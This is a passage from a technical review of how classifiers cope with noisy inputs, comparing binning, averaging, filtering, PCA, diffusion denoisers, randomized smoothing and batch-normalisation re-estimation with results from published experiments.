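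*On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* reports good results with piecewise-linear encoding, but these don't settle the question either, because this encoding keeps each value's position within its bin, which plain binning discards.

### The cost on clean images

For images, researchers usually state bin coarseness in bits, where b bits give 2ᵇ brightness levels. In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Panda, Chakraborty and Roy trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with different numbers of levels per colour channel, replacing each value with the midpoint of its bin. The last column gives the typical rounding error for evenly spread values, w/√12.

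| Bits | Brightness levels | Clean accuracy | Rounding error, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 88.9% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 16 | 87.1% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 8 | 86.6% | 0.036 |
| 2 | 4 | 82% | 0.072 |

Going from 256 levels to eight lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and going from eight to four lowered it by almost 5 more. These differences are not very precise. In another experiment, Panda and colleagues trained the same type of network for 40 passes through the data instead of 20, and got 86.5% accuracy with 256 levels (8 bits), 81.1% with 16 levels (4 bits) and 82% with four levels (2 bits). The network with 16 levels did slightly worse than the one with four, so differences of a few points can come from the training.

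On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reducing the input from 8 bits to 2 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Panda and colleagues suggest that more complex data sets contain more redundant detail, which binning can remove without harm. They also used a different type of network for CIFAR-100, so the data set may not be the only reason for the smaller loss.

Binning lowers accuracy even less on handwritten digits. Eykholt and colleagues turned every MNIST pixel fully black or fully white with a cut-point at 0.5 and trained a network on the result. Its clean accuracy was 98.93%, compared with 99.17% for a network trained on the original pixels, a difference of 24 errors in 10,000 test images.

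These networks learned from binned images, but some networks also tolerate coarse rounding that they haven't been trained on. Franceschi and colleagues treated rounding as a small random error, equally likely to take any value within half a bin of zero. Their theory of random noise then predicts how wide the bins can be before an image is likely to change its label:

Δ = (2ζ₀ / √π) · √d · r.

Here Δ is the bin width, d is the number of values in the image, ζ₀ is a constant of about 0.72 that they had fitted on MNIST, and r is the smallest limit on the change to each value that lets an attacker change the label. For VGG-19, the network they tested, √d is about 390, so Δ is about 315 times r. If r is 0.1 of a brightness level for a photograph, the formula predicts that the photograph would keep its label with bins 32 levels wide, which leaves eight levels, or 3 bits.

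Franceschi and colleagues checked the prediction on 8,000 ImageNet photographs and found it a good approximation. Most photographs kept their label when rounded to about 3 bits, although the rounding visibly distorted them.

Their method was gentler than rounding to fixed bins of equal width. They used minimum-variance quantisation, which fits the levels to each picture, and dithering, which varies the rounding from pixel to pixel to keep the average brightness of an area about right. They measured whether the label stayed the same, not whether it was correct, and they didn't add noise before rounding.

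If the values are evenly spread, the rounding error at 3 bits is about 0.036 of the range, less than half the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The experiment therefore shows that VGG-19 tolerates small errors, but not that rounding would remove larger ones.

### Larger gains against adversaries

Most experiments on binning and robustness use adversarial perturbations instead of random noise. The table shows accuracy under attack in three of them. None of the networks was trained on adversarial examples. The attack size is the most that the attack can change each feature, as a share of that feature's range.

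| Data and binning | Attack size | Raw inputs | Binned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four levels (Panda and colleagues) | 0.03 | 61.1% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, two levels (Eykholt and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0% | 74.6% |
| 24 tables, fixed quantile bins (Xia and colleagues) | 0.1 | 37% | 53% |
| 24 tables, D1-Layer (Xia and colleagues) | 0.1 | 37% | 71% |
| 24 tables, D2-Layer (Xia and colleagues) | 0.1 | 37% | 65% |

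All of these results except the MNIST one are for the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the network's error, then moves every feature by the same amount in that direction. The MNIST test used a stronger attack that takes many small steps.

Xia and colleagues built binning into the network's first layer, with five bins per feature. Their D1-Layer learns its cut-points along with the network's weights. Their D2-Layer calculates new quantile cut-points for each batch of inputs, even after training.

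The paper reports clean accuracy for each table only for the ordinary network, which averaged 89%, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gap between that figure and the D1-Layer's 71% comes from the attack and how much from binning.

Some of their results also raise the same problem as the steadiness measure. One variant of the D1-Layer had identical accuracy, to two decimal places, under three attacks on 18 of the 24 tables. This would happen if the network gave nearly every row the same class. On the Adult income data, for example, accuracy was 76% each time, which is roughly the share of the larger class. The variant in the table above has identical results on only four tables, so this can't explain its whole advantage.

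The D2-Layer also did well when Xia and colleagues replaced every test value x with x⁵ + x + 300, without attacks or random noise. Average accuracy was 89% with the D2-Layer, 60% for the ordinary network and 54% with fixed bins. The change keeps the values in the same order, so new quantile cut-points put them back in nearly the same bins. Gaussian noise changes the order of the values, and recalculating the cut-points can't restore the original order.

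### When an attack cannot see across a cut-point

Many attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how much the network's error changes when an input changes very slightly. Binning makes this measurement useless. The gradient is zero within a bin, because the network's input stays constant there, and doesn't exist at a cut-point, where the input jumps.

A value of 0.49 lies just below a cut-point at 0.5. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction in which to move the value, although adding 0.02 would put it in the next bin. The network looks robust because the attack fails to find a nearby error. Gaussian noise does not depend on the gradient, and with σ = 0.02 it pushes this value across the cut-point 31% of the time.

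*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper that reported weaknesses in thermometer encoding, describes a way around this problem. The attacker uses the real binning step to compute the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Eykholt and colleagues used this method on a binarised network that they had also trained on adversarial examples, and the network still classified 91% of the attacked digits correctly. They don't say whether they used it to get the 74.6% in the table.

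Xia and colleagues, by contrast, present the D2-Layer's lack of a gradient as one of its strengths. An attacker could remove this advantage by approximating the gradient, so the D2-Layer's results may overstate its robustness. This is less of a concern for the D1-Layer, because its training already passes an approximate gradient through the binning step.

In the experiments of Panda and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy fell sharply when the attack size reached around half a bin's width. Their CIFAR-10 network used four brightness levels, so each bin was 64 of the original 256 levels wide and its midpoint was 32 levels from its edges. The network was 79.1% accurate when the attack moved each value by 8 levels, 79.3% at 16 and 39.6% at 32. On MNIST, half a bin is 0.125 of the brightness range, and accuracy fell from 97.4% at an attack size of 0.1 to 35.4% at 0.2.

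In both cases, accuracy collapsed once the attack could move a value by half a bin. This would happen if the attack started from already binned images, because every value would then be at the midpoint of its bin and rounding would undo any smaller change.

Camera noise, however, enters before binning, when a pixel can be anywhere in its bin. With four levels and σ equal to 16 of the original 256 levels, Gaussian noise would move about 3% of pixels into a different bin if they all started at midpoints, and about 15% if they were evenly spread. The pixel values of colour photographs don't form well-separated groups, as Chen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, so many of them will be close to a cut-point.

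### Why these results do not transfer to Gaussian noise

In one respect, binning protects less well against Gaussian noise than against an attack with a size limit, because the noise occasionally moves a pixel much further than that limit. In the MNIST test of Eykholt and colleagues, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so a fully black or fully white pixel could never cross the cut-point at 0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 34 such pixels across it in each image.

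However, an ordinary network loses much less accuracy to Gaussian noise than to an attack, which leaves less for binning to recover. The attack in that MNIST test reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 99.17% to zero. Ford and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network was still 96.9% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, so a perfect defence could have added only about 3 points.

In the same experiment, the thresholding network was less accurate under Gaussian noise than an ordinary network, even though it resisted attacks of limited size. It learned its thresholds during adversarial training, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 might do better.

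## Filtering, averaging and re-normalising noisy inputs

Binning treats each value separately, so it gives the same output for an accurate reading of 0.41 and for a true value of 0.37 that noise has raised to 0.41. Further readings, related features or a model of clean inputs can help to distinguish the two cases. Methods that use this extra information can remove noise that binning would leave or enlarge, but they need more time or computation, and they fail when the extra information is missing or misleading.

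### Repeated measurements

Suppose an instrument measures the same quantity n times with independent errors. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average reading has a noise level of

σ/√n.

Averaging four readings of an input halves the noise's standard deviation, and averaging 100 reduces it to a tenth. The probability that noise flips a prediction can fall much faster. For a linear classifier with a margin of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, averaging four readings lowers this probability from 16% to 2.3%, and averaging sixteen lowers it to 0.003%. The information limit on fixed preprocessing doesn't apply to averaging, because each reading adds new data.

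Averaging works less well if the errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the noise level of the average of n readings is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.25, four readings reduce the noise only to 0.66σ, and no number of readings can bring it below 0.5σ. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias, such as the one from the loose wristband. The quantity being measured must also stay constant across the readings, since averaging a pulse over ten minutes would hide a short burst of abnormal beats.

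### Filters and principal components

An image filter uses neighbouring pixels as extra readings of the same brightness. Replacing each pixel with the mean of the 3 × 3 block around it reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from σ to σ/3. This does no harm in an evenly lit area, but it turns a white line one pixel wide on a black background into a grey band three pixels wide, at a third of the brightness. A median filter uses the middle value of the block, so a few extreme pixels hardly affect the result. Non-local means searches a wider window for pixels whose surroundings look similar and averages those, so it can average along a line rather than across it.

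The columns of a table have no natural neighbours, but they may be correlated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A developer can keep the first k of d directions and discard the rest. Noise that is independent and equally strong in every column is spread evenly over all directions, so only k/d of its variance remains. If nine features all measure the same quantity, keeping one direction replaces each by their average and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third. If 30 standardised features are uncorrelated, every direction has the same variance, and discarding half of them removes half the signal along with half the noise.

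PCA also ignores the labels, so it can discard information that separates the classes. In the earlier example, measurement A separates ill from healthy patients almost perfectly on clean data, but its variance is only 0.01, compared with 0.34 for B, so the first component is almost entirely B. Using a classifier trained on clean values of that component raises the error rate on clean inputs from about one in 15 million to 4.3%, but lowers it on noisy inputs from 29% to 7.7%. PCA helps with noisy inputs here because the small variance that made it discard A also makes A vulnerable to noise. If the developer standardises the features first, A and B get equal weight, and the error rates are 0.04% on clean inputs and 19% on noisy ones.

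In their theory, Turgeman and Tirer avoid the loss on clean data by assuming that each class has the same spread in every direction. The direction between the classes then has the most variance, so an algorithm can find it from unlabelled examples. They also found, counterintuitively, that the largest relative gain from this processing increases as the classes become better separated.

### Denoising first or training on the noise

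Before using a filter, a developer should ask whether a network trained directly on noisy images would do better. Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number digits from Google Street View). They made ten noisy copies of each data set, five with Gaussian noise and five with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels). They then made a denoised version of each copy, using non-local means for Gaussian noise and a 3 × 3 median filter for salt-and-pepper noise. With the original, this gave 21 versions of each data set. They trained one network on each version and tested it on all 21.

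The table gives accuracy (in %) under Gaussian noise when the training and test images came from the same version. The noise levels are on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so they run from about 4% to 20% of the range.

| σ | MNIST, noisy | MNIST, denoised | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-10, denoised | SVHN, noisy | SVHN, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 99.03 | – | 81.92 | – | 94.38 | – |
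| 10 | 99.16 | 98.85 | 80.07 | 80.16 | 94.15 | 94.45 |
| 20 | 98.75 | 98.78 | 77.27 | 75.83 | 92.84 | 92.10 |
| 30 | 98.98 | 98.67 | 73.09 | 71.56 | 90.15 | 87.93 |
| 40 | 98.90 | 98.51 | 69.91 | 66.25 | 88.49 | 84.55 |
| 50 | 98.60 | 98.14 | 66.08 | 62.77 | 85.42 | 79.87 |

Denoising did better in only three of the 15 comparisons, and by at most 0.3 points. With one network per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance. At σ = 50, denoising lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on SVHN.

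The denoised images were nevertheless closer to the originals. On SVHN at σ = 50, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error, rose from 14.7 to 22.3 dB, which means the squared error fell by more than 80%. A smaller pixel error therefore does not guarantee better classification. Nazaré and colleagues think the filter blurred away details that the network needed, and that other filter settings might do better.

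The median filter was much more successful against salt-and-pepper noise, doing better in 12 of 15 comparisons. With half of the CIFAR-10 pixels affected, it raised accuracy from 54.0% to 66.3%. This makes sense because an affected pixel retains nothing of its original value, so replacing it with a neighbour's value loses little, whereas a pixel with Gaussian noise still carries information that the network can use.

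Networks trained on noisy images also generalised better than those trained on denoised images. Averaged over all 21 test versions of CIFAR-10, the network trained on original images scored 43.5%, the one trained on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 40 scored 51.8%, and the one trained on denoised copies of those noisy images scored 41.8%. For Gaussian noise, the noisy version was the better training set in 14 of 15 such comparisons. However, these averages include tests of networks trained on denoised images with inputs that had not been denoised, a mismatch that a developer would normally avoid.

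*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that making as little as 5% of the training data noisy substantially improved performance on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

### Learned denoisers in front of a fixed classifier

Denoising is more attractive when retraining the classifier is impossible or too expensive, because it makes noisy images more like the clean ones the classifier was trained on.

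Recent work often denoises inputs with diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. In training, the model learns to predict the Gaussian noise that has been added to images in known amounts. To generate a picture, it starts from random pixels and removes noise in many small steps. To denoise one, it starts from the corrupted picture instead, usually with some more noise added.

Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringTTA*, compared several such denoisers as preprocessing for a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs, at the highest corruption severity in ImageNet-C. DiffPure, originally a defence against adversarial perturbations, adds a little noise and then removes it. DDA also keeps the low-frequency patterns of the corrupted picture while the diffusion model regenerates the fine detail. Their own method, SteeringTTA, develops four candidate restorations in parallel and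 favours those that the classifier confidently assigns to one of its initially plausible classes.

| Denoiser | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 8.2% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| DDA | 50.4% | 51.4% | 18.6% | 31.1% |
| SteeringTTA | 52.6% | 53.4% | 18.4% | 31.6% |

DDA raised accuracy under Gaussian noise almost tenfold without any change to the classifier. The further gain from SteeringTTA is uncertain because it comes from a single run and amounts to 11 of the 500 test pictures per corruption. DiffPure's failure shows that using a diffusion model isn't enough. It probably failed because it removes about as much noise as it adds, far less than these pictures already contain.

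None of the three denoisers works on fog, which is a mainly low-frequency disturbance. DDA preserves low-frequency patterns and can strengthen them. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the classifier labelled a frost-covered picture of a fire salamander as a garden spider but ranked the salamander in its top five predictions. After DDA, its top prediction was "spider web", and the salamander was no longer in the top 25.

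Denoising also takes a lot of computation. SteeringTTA uses 50 denoising steps for each of its four restorations, or about 200 runs of a large model per picture, compared with a single run of the classifier. It is unclear whether these denoisers beat retraining. The noise-trained ResNet-50s of Rusak and colleagues classified 58% to 67% of pictures with Gaussian noise correctly, but those figures are averages over all five severities, not results for the strongest.

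A denoiser that works independently of the classifier may remove details needed to identify the class. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) therefore denoises the image and the classifier's scores together, so that each guides the other. On all but the easiest image sets, this consistently did better than restoring the image before classifying it. The noise in these tests replaced 15% or 30% of the pixels rather than being added to all of them.

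Other methods use the diffusion model to adapt the classifier itself to the test images. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports gains on ImageNet-C of 21.9 points for a ResNet-50 and 15.7 to 23.3 points for two other networks.

### Averaging over the possible clean values

A denoiser gives the classifier one restored input, although several different clean inputs could have produced the same reading. Ahmad and Tresp (1993), in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, instead run the classifier on every possible clean input and average the results. If z is the noisy reading and x the clean value,

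P(class | z) = ∫ P(class | x) p(z | x) p(x) dx / ∫ p(z | x) p(x) dx.

P(class | x) is the output of a classifier trained on clean data, p(z | x) is the probability density of getting the reading z when the true value is x, and p(x) describes how common each clean value is.

Suppose a classifier predicts "ill" with certainty above 0.5 and "healthy" with certainty below it. The reading is 0.55, σ is 0.1, and the clean value is 0.4 for nine patients in ten and 0.6 for the rest. Given the reading directly, the classifier predicts "ill" with certainty. A reading of 0.55 is 2.7 times as likely if the clean value is 0.6 as if it is 0.4, but 0.4 is nine times as common. Averaging the classifier's output over the two possible clean values therefore gives a 23% probability of illness. Classifying the best single estimate of the clean value, 0.446, would give "healthy" with certainty and hide that 23%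 risk.

The method requires knowing both the noise level and the distribution of clean inputs. Ahmad and Tresp tested it on recognising seven hand gestures from ten numbers describing fingertip positions. They added large uniform errors to randomly chosen features and counted an answer as right if the correct gesture was among the top two. When many features were noisy, a network that also modelled the distribution of inputs did significantly better than two that did not, although those two were more accurate on clean test data.

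Calculating the integral can take a lot of computation. With ten trial values for each of 30 noisy features, it would take 10³⁰ runs of the classifier. Ahmad and Tresp avoid this with a network built from Gaussian bumps, each covering a region of the input space. For Gaussian noise, the exact adjustment is to add σ² to each bump's variance along the noisy feature, which reduces that feature's influence on the result.

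For ordinary networks, *Efficient Methods for Dealing with Missing Data in Supervised Learning* (Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad, 1995) uses the training examples as candidate clean values and gives more weight to those that match the reading. The authors tested this on missing features, which are equivalent to features with unlimited noise. With five of the ten gesture features missing, and using only the ten nearest training examples for each test, the correct gesture was among the top two more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 60% when they filled the gaps with averages. They say the method extends easily to noisy inputs, but they did not test this.

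With enough data, a network trained on noisy inputs learns the same average without calculating it for each new input. The explicit calculation is more useful when σ varies between readings, because it needs only a new value of σ rather than a new network. Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier (1994), in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data*, give this as one reason to model input noise explicitly. They also show that the calculation is unnecessary if the network's output is nearly linear over the range of the noise. Using the reading directly then gives about the right answer on average, though individual predictions may still vary a great deal.

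### Voting over copies with added noise

Randomized smoothing also combines many predictions for one input, but it adds noise instead of trying to remove it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of the input, add fresh Gaussian noise to each, classify them all and choose the most common class. The purpose is a guarantee against adversarial perturbations. Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. The vote then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

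R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, R is 0.32 when p = 0.9 and 0.58 when p = 0.99. The same formula estimates a linear classifier's margin from its errors in noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a safe distance for a classifier with a boundary of any shape.

The guarantee covers the vote, not the network's prediction for a single input, and it doesn't show that the winning class is correct. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to find a lower bound on p that fails at most 0.1% of the time, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Predicting without a guarantee took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can force such abstentions even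 within the guaranteed distance.

The underlying network has to be accurate on noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with noise augmentation. At σ = 0.25, the vote was correct on 67% of ImageNet photographs, and on 49% it was both correct and guaranteed not to change under input changes of length up to 0.5. At σ = 1.0, it was correct and guaranteed up to length 3.0 on 12% of photographs, but accuracy without any attack fell to 44%.

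These distances are tiny compared with ordinary Gaussian noise, which has a length of about 388σ on an ImageNet photograph. A guarantee for changes up to 0.5 therefore covers typical noise only up to a σ of 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The vote may well stay the same under much stronger noise, but this isn't guaranteed.

Voting over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of one reading does not average out sensor noise, because every copy contains the same sensor error plus some new noise. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, the vote always agrees with its prediction on the original reading, so voting corrects none of the errors caused by sensor noise. Averaging a hundred separate readings would reduce the sensor noise to a tenth.

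A denoiser can make smoothing work with a classifier trained only on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a version of smoothing that passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model before classifying it. The method chooses the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, which is known because the user added the noise. In the notation of *Beyond Classification* (2025), that stage satisfies σ² = (1 − α)/α, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion process adds noise. For σ = 0.5 in the model's own units, α is 0.8, and the method multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 before denoising it. A single denoising step can replace the usual long series, which reduces computation when each prediction needs many copies.

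### Re-estimating the network's normalisation statistics

Noise also changes the typical size of the signals inside a network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise these signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps using the means and standard deviations from its training images. These don't match the signals that noisy images produce, so later layers receive signals on a scale they were not trained on.

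Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculate the means and variances from the test images, without labels or retraining. For small batches, they mix the old and new values:

μ = (N·μ_train + n·μ_test) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much the training values count. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training values get two thirds of the weight.

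On ImageNet-C, this raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Its error rate fell for every corruption, including Gaussian noise. For Gaussian, shot and impulse noise together, it fell from 73.3% to 58.4%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports significant gains from the same technique.

Re-estimation corrects the scale of the signals but does not remove the noise in them, and it improves accuracy less than training on noise does. The two methods can be combined. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on learned noise, and re-estimation raised its average accuracy from 50.4% to 58.0%.

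The batch must represent the images being classified. Using test statistics alone, the adapted network needed about eight images to do better than the original, and most of the benefit came with 16 to 32. Giving some weight to the training values made even a single image useful. But when Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities in the same batches, the error rate barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%. They also advise shuffling the test images, because a batch that contains mostly one class would shift the statistics for reasons unrelated to noise.

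Normalisation statistics computed from noisy images can severely reduce accuracy on clean ones. Networks adapted to the three kinds of noise misclassified 93.6% of clean ImageNet photographs on average. A camera that alternates between dark and bright scenes would therefore need separate statistics for each, or a running average that quickly discounts old images.

The method is less useful for some newer networks. Many vision transformers have no batch normalisation layers, so they have no stored statistics to replace. Schneider and colleagues also found almost no benefit for a network that has these layers but was trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images before ImageNet. Re-estimation slightly increased the error of the largest such network.
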